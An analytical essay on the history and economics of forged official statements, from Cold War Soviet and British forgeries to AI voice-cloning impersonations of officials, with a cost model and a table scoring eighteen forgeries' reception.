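# Does Generative AI Change the Economics of Forging Officials' Statements?

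## What does it take to forge an official's words?

A forged official statement is words, in any medium, that someone falsely presents as written or spoken by a named official. The practice is old. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) lists forms including official acts, circulars, minutes, memoranda and letters. One famous case it cites is the Tanaka Memorial, a plan of conquest that a Japanese prime minister supposedly presented to the emperor in 1927. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images and video on request, has added new methods, including voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's voice from recordings.

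Forgeries of officials' words have ranged from a fake telegram to AI-generated voice messages. In January 1983, a forged US State Department telegram numbered 249222 circulated in Austria. In it, the department planned to use the CIA to train émigré activists and send them back to their home countries, and to keep this from friendly governments "under any circumstances". The real telegram 249222 advised the American consulate in Shanghai on a visa case, according to a State Department report in the Reagan Library's *Active Measures* file. In June 2025, someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and left AI-generated voice messages and texts for at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025).

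The Rubio messages were an impersonation, a forgery in which the forger poses as the official in a message or conversation with a chosen target. The Austrian telegram was a forged document, and nobody had to pose as anyone in conversation.

Forgeries also differ in their audience. Public forgeries are meant for publication, while private forgeries go only to chosen recipients, so the supposed author may never hear of them. For example, someone quietly gave members of the Belgian Cabinet a letter in the name of a US Air Force colonel. The US State Department, in *Soviet Active Measures* (1983), thought the damage from private forgeries was harder to assess because the supposed author often gets no chance to set the record straight.

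Forging an official's message is different from hacking the official's real account and sending false messages from it, because a recipient who checks the number or address of a hacked account will find nothing wrong. One campaign can include both. In *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI described callers and texters who posed as senior officials and then asked for an authentication code, which let them sync their own device with the victim's contact list. In an earlier notice, from May 2025, the FBI said the aim of such approaches was to gain access to personal accounts.

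Misquotation differs from forgery because a reporter vouches for the quote under their own name, and anyone with the original can correct it, while a forger presents the fake as the original. A mostly genuine document can still be a forgery. A 1982 manual by the US International Communication Agency, in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) file, counts altered official papers and composites of several documents as forgeries, along with complete inventions. Satirists also put words in officials' mouths, but they expect the audience to notice. If someone removes the label from a satirical clip and passes it on as real, that person, not the satirist, is the forger.

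### The forger's tasks

A Mexican case from October 2026 shows the work from start to finish. Authorities in the State of Mexico allege that a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, two of their children and a bodyguard extorted money by posing as senior officials. The officials included Supreme Court justices, governors and staff of the presidency, according to Aristegui Noticias in *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026). A judge has opened proceedings against all five. The details that follow are the prosecution's account, and no court has yet ruled on it.

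The forger begins by choosing a target and a claim. The Mexican group targeted politicians, officials and business people whom the former treasurer had come to know while in government. It asked them for money for supposed political operations, for speeding up payments, and for jobs and contracts. According to the State Department, Soviet forgers avoided specific allegations that someone could disprove, exploited existing tensions, and timed their forgeries to events. A forged Commerce Department memorandum on trade reached journalists and European officials just before the Versailles economic summit of June 1982.

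The forger also needs samples of how the official writes or speaks. For paper forgeries, these were letterheads, forms and signatures, and the 1982 manual in the Reagan Library came with advice to embassies to control access to them, as well as to staff rosters and appointment schedules. The Mexican group gathered its material by telephone. According to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026), members first called victims posing as the private secretaries of high officials, which won trust and yielded personal and professional details for later calls. Voice cloning needs recordings, which most senior officials supply whenever they speak in public.

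The next step is making the fake, and its fabrication cost includes models, skills and tools. According to an estimate in the 1982 manual, most major Soviet forgeries took months of intensive effort, though one classified cable took only two weeks. Small mistakes exposed otherwise good forgeries. One forged letter from General Alexander Haig, then NATO's commander, began "Dear Joseph", though Haig habitually addressed the recipient as "Dear Joe". The Mexican group allegedly used AI to produce whole conversations between officials, which it then forwarded to victims as text or voice messages.

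The delivery cost is the cost of getting a finished fake to its target without revealing who made it. For a public forgery, the delicate moment is surfacing, when its audience first sees it. Cold War forgers usually mailed photocopies in envelopes with a false return address or none, often with a letter from a supposed insider too frightened to sign. The forger then hopes for replay, in which other media repeat the forgery until nobody remembers where it started. Impersonators reach their targets more directly. In the campaign that the FBI described, they typically opened with a text message and moved the target to an encrypted app almost at once. In the Mexican case, investigators seized 19 telephones.

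Whether the target believes the fake depends only partly on its quality. The US State Department thought the recipient's existing opinions often mattered as much as the forger's skill, and wrote that most forgeries would have little effect if recipients weren't ready to accept them. Impersonators build that readiness in conversation by raising a subject the target knows well, then perhaps mentioning a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board.

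Last, the forger has to escape blame. Photocopies helped, since no laboratory could examine the original. The Mexican group asked for cash, because the former treasurer's record had put him on a banking blacklist, and ran transfers through his daughter's architecture and construction firm when it had to use a bank. Investigators say they matched some of the seized telephones and SIM cards to numbers connected with victims, which helped tie the suspects to the calls. The authorities date the scheme to at least 2021, and on their account AI supplied the imitation but not the contacts, telephones or cash.

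### What an attempt costs and when it pays

The closest published model of these costs is *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), by Micah Musser of Georgetown University. It compares people writing propaganda posts by hand with people reviewing posts drafted by a language model. Musser's cost model includes a fixed cost for acquiring or adapting the software, a cost for each usable post, and a penalty each time a provider detects the misuse and closes the account. Musser put that penalty at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average.

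Musser's subject was bulk posting, and a forger of ministers' words is in a different trade. He makes few fakes, so fixed costs weigh more heavily on each. If someone catches him he may face prison, or his government a diplomatic scandal, which is a good deal worse than opening a new account. And Musser compared only costs, since every method in the model yields the same posts. With forged statements the chance that the thing works is half the question. Adding it gives:

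Expected gain per attempt = sV − (F/n + c + d + eL)

Here s is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the forger, and F is the fixed cost of skills and tools, spread over n attempts. Each further fake costs c to fabricate and d to deliver. The last term multiplies e, the chance of being caught, by L, the resulting loss. Being caught means that someone traces the forgery to the forger, not just that someone recognises it as a fake, which happens far more often and may cost the forger nothing.

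An attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success, s, is greater than its total cost divided by V, the gain from a success. For example, a forger who spends 20 per attempt and gains 100 from each success needs to succeed more than one time in five.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of skills, tools and the fake itself by 99% and changes nothing else. The figures below are invented, and the currency is arbitrary. One forger is a state service with specialist staff and a careful delivery operation. The other is an amateur who sends messages from a phone and, for simplicity, runs no risk of being caught.

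| Cost per attempt (invented) | State service, before | State service, after | Amateur, before | Amateur, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and tools (F/n) | 50,000 | 500 | – | – |
| Making the fake (c) | 20,000 | 200 | 5,000 (with skills and tools) | 50 |
| Delivery (d) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Expected loss if caught (eL) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200,000 | 130,700 | 5,500 | 550 |

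The state service saves about 35%, while the amateur saves 90%. Even if fabrication were free, the service would still pay 130,000, because it spends most of its money on covertly getting the fake to its audience.

The success rate needed to break even has fallen much further for the amateur than for the service. Suppose a success is worth a million to the service and 50,000 to the amateur. The service used to need one success in five attempts to break even, and now needs roughly one in eight. The amateur used to need one in nine and now needs one in 91, so a scheme that fails 98 times in 100 would once have lost him money but now makes a profit.

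These results depend on how the example divides costs between fabrication and delivery. If real amateurs spend heavily on telephones, accounts and stolen contact lists, their saving shrinks towards the service's. Musser gives some reason to suspect that they do, noting that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the content.

The terms can also change together. A language model that writes idiomatic English avoids the kind of mistake that exposed Soviet forgeries, which would raise s. Widespread fakes could make recipients warier and lower s again. Monitoring by AI companies could raise e, though Musser found that it imposes little cost once a forger can switch to a freely downloadable model.

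Which of these terms has AI moved, and by how much?

### What counts as success

The letter s hides a difficulty, because forgeries succeed by degrees. A four-step scale makes cases from different periods comparable:

- 0: the target ignores the forgery, or someone exposes it at once. In the early 1980s the Spanish press received a forged letter from President Reagan to the King of Spain on correct White House stationery, and journalists exposed it, as Hughes (1985), in *Active Measures*, recounts.
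- 1: someone reports it or passes it on as real. Two Nigerian newspapers did so in April 1983 with a forged US embassy memorandum about assassinating opposition politicians.
- 2: the intended target believes it. Three Finnish doctors with no known communist ties wrote to a newspaper in 1982 as though a doctored American plan for nuclear strikes on Western Europe were authentic.
- 3: it changes a decision or causes a measurable loss. A fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped relieve the man on the other end of US$3.8 million, according to Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*.

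Whether a forgery is exposed does not determine its place on this scale. The Finnish doctors wrote after the plan they believed in had been exposed repeatedly. A fraud victim may learn the truth an hour after the transfer, when the money is already gone. Soviet planners expected the supposed author to deny a published forgery promptly, but believed the denial would never fully undo the story's effect.

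Sometimes the people who expose a forgery are not its intended audience. In early December 2026, Russian state media took up a purported transcript of a call in which French President Emmanuel Macron and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed prolonging the war in Ukraine. It had first appeared in Japanese and English on a blog with no earlier posts, and it was full of grammatical errors, according to the Associated Press story *Russia summons UK and French ambassadors over alleged Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026). The French presidency called it a "crude forgery". Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, replied that Moscow had every reason to think it authentic, according to the Agence France-Presse story in Naharnet, *British ambassador leaves Russian foreign ministry after summons* (2026). Russia summoned both ambassadors. Lavrov also said he saw no point in talks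 with European nations. *A fake document alleging aggression against Russia is an ominous warning* (Eyal, 2026) connects this remark directly to the transcript.

The transcript looks like a 0 in London and Paris and a 3 in Moscow, but the 3 is doubtful. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, regards the affair as a coordinated Kremlin campaign to restate its refusal to give Europeans a seat at the negotiating table. If so, the forgery deceived nobody in the Russian government and only gave it an excuse for a decision it had already made. The evidence so far securely supports only a 1, because media outlets passed the transcript on as real.

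## How did governments forge documents during the Cold War, and at what cost?

Many Cold War forgeries were full of grammatical errors, as the transcript of the Macron–Burnham call was, although the intelligence services that made them employed specialists and could spend months on one document. According to the 1982 manual in the Reagan Library, most of the forged American documents that Washington knew about came from the Soviet Union, and some came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet officers classed forgery among their active measures, a term that covered every kind of covert influence operation, including spreading rumours.

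### From proposal to replay

According to the US State Department, the idea for a forgery by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, could come from headquarters in Moscow or from a residency, the KGB's station in a foreign country. The two then worked on it together. Who had to approve a forgery depended on how sensitive it was. The KGB's own leaders could approve some, while others went to the International Department or the Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

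Specialists then made the document under the active measures section of the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. They needed genuine letterheads and signatures, which a diplomat could sometimes get just by asking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow* (1987) describes a case in which the press attaché of the Czechoslovak embassy in Washington asked for a copy of an unclassified letter from a US Information Agency official to an American general. The official provided a specially marked copy. The Washington Post and a news magazine later received, by anonymous mail, a letter with the same marks in which the official supposedly told a senator about a campaign to exaggerate the deaths at Chernobyl. The attaché admitted sending the copy to Prague but denied any part in the forgery.

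The residency surfaced forgeries under the control of the chief of its active measures group. It usually sent them in anonymous envelopes, but in 1976 someone left a forged US Army field manual on the noticeboard of the Philippine embassy in Bangkok, with a note to President Marcos from a supposed American who objected to US military entanglements. The writer asked for no money, and Marcos had nobody to question.

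Where the KGB controlled or subsidised a newspaper, it could plant forgeries there without mailing them. Alma Fryxell's *Psywar by Forgery*, a secret CIA study that the agency released in 1995, describes how this worked in Rangoon, the capital of Burma. The KGB residency received the text from Moscow in Russian, translated it into English and gave it to one of about half a dozen receptive papers, which translated it into Burmese. The residency then checked the printed Burmese against the original Russian and reported any differences to Moscow.

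In June 1958 The Mirror, a Rangoon weekly, printed a forged letter in which the head of American naval intelligence promised continued secret help to Indonesian rebels. The forgers probably followed their usual routine and drafted it first in Russian. Two weeks later a Jakarta newspaper repeated the story. China's news agency carried the Jakarta version, and a week after that Soviet stations broadcast it to domestic audiences.

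This roundabout route was deliberate. Fryxell found that Soviet and Chinese media did most of the repeating but almost never published a forgery first. Even the East German press, which did so more often than any other open media in the bloc, accounted for only six of 32 cases. A report that credited a newspaper in Delhi or Cairo looked like foreign news. Soviet media could even make use of an exposure. When the London Sunday Times identified a State Department airgram (a message sent by air mail) as a forgery in 1976, the Soviet news agency TASS reported the article but left out the part about the forgery.

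Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, had worked in Tokyo distributing disinformation. In testimony of July 1982, also in the Reagan Library, he said that specialists in Moscow had fabricated a "will" of the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai that showed China's leaders as deeply divided. A Japanese journalist published it. He was a KGB agent and a close confidant of the owner of a newspaper that sold more than three million copies a day. Levchenko's active measures group had five case officers and about 25 agents, and could borrow from the more than 200 agents the KGB had recruited in Japan. Moscow sent the Tokyo residency three to five active measures directives a day, and Levchenko estimated that the residency carried out about a third. Many of the operations he described spread rumours by word of mouth, without documents.

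### What the counts cover

These counts come from American officials and include only the forgeries they found. Fryxell listed 32 cases from 1957 to the middle of 1959. Nine connected series accounted for 25 of them, and the other seven were isolated, usually with no follow-up. The list covers forgeries distributed internationally and does not try to count the large number that had circulated in West Germany for years. Someone published or circulated a facsimile in only 18 of the 32 cases. In the others, a newspaper or radio station quoted a text without showing it, or merely alleged that an incriminating document existed. The list also includes documents in the names of British, West German and Israeli authorities.

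Two years later, Richard Helms of the CIA appeared before a Senate subcommittee in the hearing *Communist forgeries* (1961). According to the State Department, American officials at the hearing identified 31 documents as communist forgeries. That list and Fryxell's probably overlap a good deal, so adding their totals would count many documents twice.

The 1982 manual covers a longer period but only forgeries of US documents. It puts detections at three to four a year from 1945 to 1975 and about twice as many from 1976. Fryxell's 18 facsimiles average seven a year, roughly double the manual's rate for 1945 to 1975. The late 1950s were a busy time, and forgeries came in bursts. Fryxell found only two new ones between March 1959 and May 1960, while the two blocs were trying to ease tensions. After their summit collapsed, new forgeries appeared at a rate of one a month until the American presidential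 election. The manual records the same pattern later, with very few forgeries at the height of détente in the early 1970s and more as relations soured.

These figures are minimums. A private forgery is counted only if a recipient shows it to the Americans, and a cabinet minister who believed the forgery was real had good reason to keep it to himself.

### Time and money

According to the State Department, one forged cable took two weeks to produce and most major forgeries took months, and both the time spent and the intended audience affected a forgery's quality. A forged paper for a friendly weekly in Bombay needed less care than one for the French government.

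In February 1980 the House Intelligence Committee published a CIA report on Soviet covert action. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980), the agency believed that as many as 50 KGB technicians worked on forgery, and estimated that the Soviets spent at least $200 million in 1979 on special campaigns to isolate the United States from its friends. Newsweek gave different numbers in 1981: 50 full-time agents, a budget of $50 million a year, and four or five major forgeries of official US documents annually, within a $3 billion propaganda apparatus.

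The two articles are not independent evidence. The CIA's internal memorandum *Newsweek Article Entitled "The Soviets' Dirty-Tricks Squad" of 23 November 1981* (1981) traced the Newsweek piece almost entirely to the February 1980 hearings. The CIA also had an interest in the subject, since Congress was then debating whether to loosen restrictions on the agency's own covert operations.

It is tempting to divide. At six to eight detected forgeries a year, $200 million gives $25 million to $33 million each. Newsweek's figures give $10 million to $12.5 million. Neither result means anything, for three separate reasons:

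- The $200 million paid for open propaganda as well as covert operations, and the $50 million belonged to a unit that also planted articles and spread rumours.
- The number of forgeries includes only those that somebody detected, and in Newsweek's case only the major ones.
- Much of the delivery cost sat in other budgets. Levchenko's agents in Tokyo supplied political intelligence as well as placing stories, and a subsidised newspaper in Rangoon or Bombay was available for the next forgery and for ordinary propaganda in between.

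Staff numbers give a slightly better idea of how much labor a forgery took. If 50 technicians spent a whole year making only four or five major forgeries, each took 10 to 12 years of one person's work. That is an upper limit, because the technicians surely also made undetected and minor forgeries. It is consistent with the manual's description of a small team working for several months.

No published figure splits the cost of a Soviet forgery between fabrication and delivery. Delivery took considerable effort. For a 1958 forgery of a Czech émigré newspaper in Munich, Czechoslovak intelligence burgled the paper's offices to get a current mailing list.

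### The errors that gave forgeries away

In July 1958 the Cairo daily Al Ahram published a facsimile of a State Department "circular letter" over the name of an assistant secretary, Rountree. According to this letter, any softening towards the United Arab Republic, the new union of Egypt and Syria, was a tactical device, and the American aim was to break the union up. It looked more or less like the real thing. Fryxell went through it and found almost nothing right:

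- The department had replaced the form in August 1955.
- The government had dropped the classification, "Confidential/Security Information", in November 1953.
- The department had no such thing as a "circular letter", and it did not send its "circular instructions" by cable.
- The real Circular 11 had gone out nine months earlier.
- Only the Secretary of State or an Acting Secretary signed the department's messages, never an assistant secretary.

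The forgers also got the dates wrong. The document was dated 17 April and supposedly came to light in Baghdad after the Iraqi coup of July 1958, but a clandestine radio station in Leipzig had already described it on 9 April.

Language errors exposed other forgeries. A forged letter from Nelson Rockefeller to President Eisenhower, which an East German newspaper made public in February 1957, used the British spellings "favour" and "economising". It also called a tiring discussion "tiresome", apparently a bad translation of the German *ermüdend*. The forger had taken one passage nearly word for word from the New York Times. A quarter of a century later, a forged American memorandum on NATO air exercises used the British spelling "manoeuvre". Soviet schools taught British English. Another forgery, a letter from an American recruitment firm to a South African general, mentioned "competent bodies",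 a literal translation of the Russian euphemism for the security services.

For a time, Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who had spied for Moscow and defected there, proofread the KGB's major forgeries for American usage, according to *KGB's Attempts at Political Forgery* (Anderson and Van Atta, 1985). By 1985 nobody seemed to be doing this. A language model can do it for anyone, in most written languages, and would have caught "manoeuvre", "tiresome" and "competent bodies".

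The rest of the errors need sorting, because a fluent writer can still be ignorant.

| Kind of error | Cold War example | Would a language model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "Competent bodies"; British spellings | Yes |
| Public facts | A memorandum from Commerce Secretary Baldrige that misspelled his name | Yes, if the forger checks |
| Current office practice | The Rountree form, classification and signatory | Only with recent genuine papers to copy |
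| Private knowledge | Haig's "Dear Joseph"; an official out of town on the date of his letter | Rarely; someone has to find out |
| Physical traces | Two forgeries from the same typewriter; marks on a copied letterhead | No |

Forging a current document requires knowledge of current office practice, which governments don't publish. The KGB had a whole service for collecting current papers and still fell behind. Forging the Rountree circular required somebody who had recently seen a real one. A model trained on the many declassified cables now in archives might well produce a passable State Department circular for 1958, but to forge a current one, an AI forger still needs somebody who has recently seen the real thing, or a stolen mailbox, which would also show private details such as who calls whom "Joe".

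Forgers deliberately included some of the features that exposed their work. They stamped documents with high classifications because secrets attract editors, and the forged field manual bore a top-secret stamp that no genuine field manual has. They also had to include a damaging sentence. One forged cable described the United States "forcing" its NATO allies to accept a position, and officials who had handled real cables noticed because American diplomats did not write that way. A model can soften the phrasing, but a sentence mild enough to sound like a diplomat's may not be scandalous enough to report.

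How much the errors mattered depended on the reader. Fryxell thought they did less harm than expected when a forgery was aimed at the public, and the State Department noted that readers outside English-speaking countries might not notice them. Officials read forgeries sent to them privately more closely. In July 1957, East German intelligence mailed a senior French official in West Germany a letter in the name of an American diplomat in Bonn, who supposedly urged Washington to support German ultranationalists. Fryxell judged the letter convincing enough to have damaged relations with France if its makers had not typed it on a machine they had used for other propaganda. Unlike a misspelling, the typing pointed to the forger as well as to the forgery, and better prose would not have hidden it.

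### The photocopier

The office photocopier made forgery easier long before generative AI. According to the 1982 manual, it replaced photographic forgery and allowed "cutting and pasting". A forger could combine a false text with a real signature and letterhead, then send out as many copies as he liked. Some forgeries required almost no writing. In the autumn of 1982, the Northrop aircraft company invited prospective customers to watch test flights of a fighter. A forger put the name of the South African air force's commander on an invitation, turning it into false evidence that an American firm was breaking the arms embargo.

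Releasing only a copy of a forgery also prevented laboratory tests of the original, and a blurred copy hid small faults. The widely circulated field manual, for example, was rather fuzzy. But the marks on the Information Agency letter remained visible in the copy, and the photocopied envelope that accompanied the Northrop letter showed a 20-cent stamp, too little postage for a letter sent abroad.

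Forgers could now make a fake with less labour and better hide how they had made it. Photocopiers spread through offices during the 1960s, yet American officials detected very few Soviet forgeries in the early 1970s. The increase came after 1976, and the manual's compilers attributed it to worsening relations between the superpowers. Major forgeries still took months in 1982, when photocopiers were in general use. Cutting and pasting had saved labour at one step, but somebody still had to choose the lie, get it approved, find the genuine papers and arrange the delivery.

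The comparison with AI is limited because a photocopier could reproduce a signature but could not write the letter or imitate a voice, and many Soviet forgeries failed because of their writing. The detection figures are also rough, and would miss any increase in forgery by people the American government was not watching.

### British forgeries

Western governments also forged documents. *UK "Black" Productions*, by the historian Rory Cormac, uses British files declassified in 2019 and 2020 to examine around 350 operations that the Information Research Department, the Foreign Office's secret propaganda arm, ran between 1951 and 1975. "Black" propaganda means material with a false source. Some operations used invented groups, such as a think tank with supposed offices in eight cities, and others used forgeries of real organisations. The files contradict Herbert Romerstein, the US Information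 Agency's expert on Soviet disinformation, who told Anderson and Van Atta in 1985 that nobody but the KGB did this sort of thing. He also said he had never seen a forged Gorbachev letter.

Most of the forgeries were attributed to institutions, so only a few come close to being forged statements by a named official. Romerstein may well have been right that no forged Gorbachev letter existed. But the British forged at least 11 bulletins of Novosti, a Soviet press agency, between 1965 and 1972, along with statements from China's state news agency and from Soviet-backed peace and youth organisations. After the Arab defeat in the war of June 1967, they forged a Novosti release that criticised Egypt's President Nasser for wasting Soviet equipment, then a Muslim Brotherhood leaflet denouncing the release.

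Cormac found that most of the content was accurate, though selective, and officials used this to justify the method. He reasonably doubts that justification. In 1963, after Bulgarian police clashed with African students, the department forged a reply from the World Federation of Democratic Youth, a Soviet front, that called Africans "primitive". The department wanted to anger African students, and the insult was useful because it appeared to come from the federation.

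Ministers knew of the programme and sometimes drove it. In June 1964 the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, told the department to target Ghana, and later that year the new Labour foreign secretary wanted to keep the ability to make black propaganda. The chain resembled the Soviet one in most other respects. A forgery took months of planning and needed good intelligence and the right letterheads, signatures, envelopes, paper and even staples. Officials thought carefully about which city to post it from. Hans Welser, who directed the section, wrote that the work took a "skill which is not very common". Those who had it were an odd mixture of refugees, former journalists and daughters of aristocrats, according to SpyCast (2026), the podcast of the International Spy Museum in Washington.

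The section also tried to direct blame for its forgeries elsewhere. When it forged a booklet from the International Union of Students in 1962, it hid clues that would make experienced readers suspect the Chinese, so that even a failed forgery would stir up trouble between Moscow and Beijing. Such precautions were often unnecessary because the targets assumed the CIA was responsible.

The British files are the forger's own records, so they help in judging the American counts of Soviet forgeries. The small British section ran 350 operations in 25 years, an average of 14 a year, and Cormac ranks it far below its Soviet and American counterparts. The British figure includes invented groups, which the American counts leave out, but it still suggests that three or four Soviet forgeries a year is a fraction of the real total. The CIA's output is harder to judge. Cormac cites an estimate that black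 propaganda made up around 2% of the agency's propaganda, which he thinks would still be a huge number by British standards, but not all of it would have been forgery.

The British records also show that cost limited state forgery. Operations peaked in 1966, and Cormac attributes their decline from 1969 largely to money. Black productions were expensive and slow, and the department could seldom show its superiors that they had worked. When its budget was cut in the early 1970s, it moved towards cheaper methods. In the year from October 1973, it placed about 650 articles through press outlets it controlled or could supply, about 100 more than the year before, while forgeries and fake groups fell to a handful.

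## How often did forgeries work before AI?

The British officials could seldom show that a black production had worked because, like any forger, they knew what they had sent out but could not easily see any effect it had on other people's newspapers or governments. People on the receiving end can see more, and two American lists trace individual forgeries from their first appearance to their reception. An annex to the 1982 manual in the Reagan Library describes ten, and a 1983 US State Department note also describes ten. Two forgeries appear on both lists, so together they cover 18.

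### Eighteen forgeries and their reception

Each forgery below gets the highest step the evidence supports on the four-step scale. Publication by Soviet media or Communist Party newspapers doesn't count, because those outlets knowingly helped the forger.

| Forgery and year it surfaced | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Field manual FM 30-31B (1975) | Press in more than 20 countries printed it or wrote about it; some readers still believe it | 2 |
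| Doctored US war plans (1967) | Resurfaced more than 20 times; Finnish doctors believed them | 2 |
| President Carter's speech rebuking Greece (1977) | Two Athens newspapers printed it | 1 |
| State Department telegram on Greece and Turkey (1978) | Reached the floor of the Greek parliament | 1 |
| Letter from NATO's Joseph Luns about journalists (1978) | A Belgian and a Dutch newspaper ran it | 1 |
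| Captain Green's letter on infant deaths in Naples (1979) | Two Italian newspapers carried it | 1 |
| General Haig's letter to Luns (1982) | A Belgian weekly printed it; Belgian radio and television reported it | 1 |
| Aviation recruiter's letter to South Africa (1982) | Several African newspapers carried it | 1 |
| Northrop's letter to South Africa (1982) | A Paris newsweekly and a Zambian daily printed it | 1 |
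| State Department airgram on bribery (1976) | The Sunday Times exposed it | 0 |
| Ambassador Eilts's memorandum on Sadat (1977) | Egypt's government made inquiries; no press coverage | 0 |
| Vice President Mondale's interview (1978) | Nobody printed it | 0 |
| Colonel Heard's letter on Zaire (1978–79) | Belgium's government distrusted it | 0 |
| Letter from William Clark on a Greek coup (1982) | An Athens daily cast doubt on it | 0 |
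| Memorandum on NATO air exercises (1982) | Italy's ANSA news agency exposed it | 0 |
| Commerce Department memorandum on a gas pipeline (1982) | Unknown | – |
| Defense Secretary Weinberger's Falklands statement (1982) | Unknown; it circulated among diplomats in Washington | – |
| Defense Department paper on Lebanon (1982) | Unknown; it circulated in Arab countries | – |

Of the 15 forgeries with a known outcome, six (40%) score 0, seven (47%) score 1, two (13%) score 2 and none scores 3. So at least one outlet or politician treated nine of them (60%) as real. The share for all 18 forgeries is between 50% and 67%, depending on the outcomes of the other three. Two of the nine are letters that purport to come from American companies rather than officials, and without them the share falls to seven in 13, or 54%.

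Most of the successes were modest. The forged letter from Haig to Luns, NATO's secretary general, discussed a possible nuclear first strike and "action of a sensitive nature" to jolt "the faint hearted" in Europe. De Nieuwe, a left-wing Belgian weekly, published it in April 1982, during a period of large anti-nuclear demonstrations. Four years earlier, the weekly had printed the other Luns letter, in which he supposedly told the American ambassador that Belgium's defence ministry was listing journalists who opposed the neutron bomb. NATO had already publicly denounced that letter, but De Nieuwe didn't mention this.

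Jeune Afrique, the Paris newsweekly, printed the Northrop letter as authentic in November 1982. The Times of Zambia then printed it too. Two months after first printing the letter, Jeune Afrique ran photocopies of it beside the company's denial and declined to say which was right.

One of the failures was the Mondale interview, which went to foreign correspondents in Paris in July 1978 as a press release from the American embassy. In it, Mondale said that neither Israel's Begin nor Egypt's Sadat was fit to make peace, and that everyone knew Begin was terminally ill. The interviewer, Karl Douglas, did not exist, and a correspondent who had doubts could ring the embassy. In the Heard letter, another failure, the American colonel confirmed that his air force would help carry Chinese advisers and weapons to Zaire. According to the manual, the forgers may have hoped that the Belgian government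 would make the letter public. The Belgians were immediately suspicious, investigated the letter, and never released it.

The bribery airgram is the hardest to classify as a success or a failure. American officials considered it a success despite its many flaws, and the Soviet news agency made some use of it. But the only independent newspaper the officials mention called it a forgery.

The war plans reached a 2 partly because much of the material was real. Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant convicted of espionage in 1965, had given Moscow at least some of the documents. According to Thomas Rid's history *Active Measures* (2020), the forgers' additions included the claim that American field commanders could decide on their own to use nuclear weapons. In June 1980 someone posted the collection, as a 125-page booklet, to British members of parliament and editors. Writing in the New Statesman,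 the investigative reporter Duncan Campbell correctly named the KGB as the source but still treated the papers as "virtually completely authentic". When he asked the American embassy whether a Russian spy had stolen them, a spokesman said nothing would indicate otherwise and only hinted at tampering. Rid thinks this reticence helped keep the leak alive, although the booklet got little press in the 1980s.

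### What the lists leave out

The 60% success rate covers only forgeries that American officials had found, followed up and thought worth writing about. At the manual's rate of detection, they found 36 to 48 forgeries from 1976 to 1981, but the annex covers ten. Its compilers were writing for embassy press officers, who learn more from published forgeries than from discarded ones, so their selection probably inflates the success rate. The State Department judged forgeries less successful overall, saying that many aimed at the media never achieved uncritical publication, or achieved it only in openly pro-communist outlets.

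Private forgeries bias the figure in the other direction, because a recipient who believes one has little reason to report it. In July 1957, East German intelligence sent a French official a letter in the name of Elim O'Shaughnessy, head of the political division at the American embassy in Bonn. France was then preoccupied with a bomb that someone had wrapped as a gift and mailed to the police chief of Strasbourg, killing his wife. Hate letters demanding Alsace-Lorraine for Germany had been mailed at the same time and from the same Paris post office as the bomb, in the name of a militant German group that East German intelligence had invented. The forged letter was well suited to its recipient because it made Washington look like a patron of such groups, which an angry French official might have feared.

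Fryxell could list this letter because it had somehow reached American analysts, who recognised the typewriter. Nobody ever published it. The KGB called operations that never became public "silent" measures. Rid argues that people deceived in private find a forgery harder to dismiss because it is never subjected to public criticism.

The Belgian verdict on the Heard letter needs similar care, because the evidence that the cabinet saw through the forgery is an ally's favorable account of its own judgment. The people who compiled the lists could read newspapers but mostly could not read other governments' minutes, so they were much more likely to notice a 1 than a 2 or a 3. The absence of any 3 is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The sample is also tiny. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968, told Rid that there were more than ten thousand disinformation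 operations during the Cold War, though many involved no forgery.

Counts of how often a forgery was replayed are weak evidence that people believed it. A forged letter from Nelson Rockefeller to Eisenhower surfaced in February 1957, and a companion memorandum in the name of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles followed in March. According to Fryxell, the two had together been replayed more than a hundred times by the end of November 1958, but about 80% of these replays were Moscow broadcasts, so the total mostly reflects Soviet efforts to spread the forgeries.

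### The field manual and its defenders

FM 30-31B, if it was a forgery, was the most widely recirculated one of the period. It purports to be a secret supplement, signed by General William Westmoreland, to a real US Army manual on intelligence work in friendly countries. Its most quoted passage says that when an allied government responds too weakly to communist subversion, army intelligence should place agents inside the radical groups and use them to launch "violent or nonviolent actions" to alert the government to the danger.

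The manual attracted little attention for three years. A Turkish newspaper mentioned it in March 1975, and someone left a copy at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok in 1976. In the spring of 1978, the Red Brigades, an Italian far-left terrorist group, kidnapped and murdered the politician Aldo Moro, and the manual now seemed to explain the murder. Two Spanish publications, El País and Triunfo, reprinted it that September. The Americans attributed the reprinting to a Spanish communist and a Cuban intelligence officer. Within months the manual also appeared in Italy, Greece, Portugal and the Netherlands, and in the summer of 1979 Portuguese-language copies circulated among army officers in Lisbon.

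American officials called the document a total fabrication at a House hearing in February 1980, and said the real manual has a Supplement A but no Supplement B. The Swiss researcher Daniele Ganser still treated the text as genuine in a 2005 book on the "stay-behind" networks, secret groups that Western European governments had set up to resist a Soviet occupation. The US State Department replied in *Misinformation about "Gladio/Stay Behind" Networks Resurfaces* (2006) that an old Soviet forgery had fooled him.

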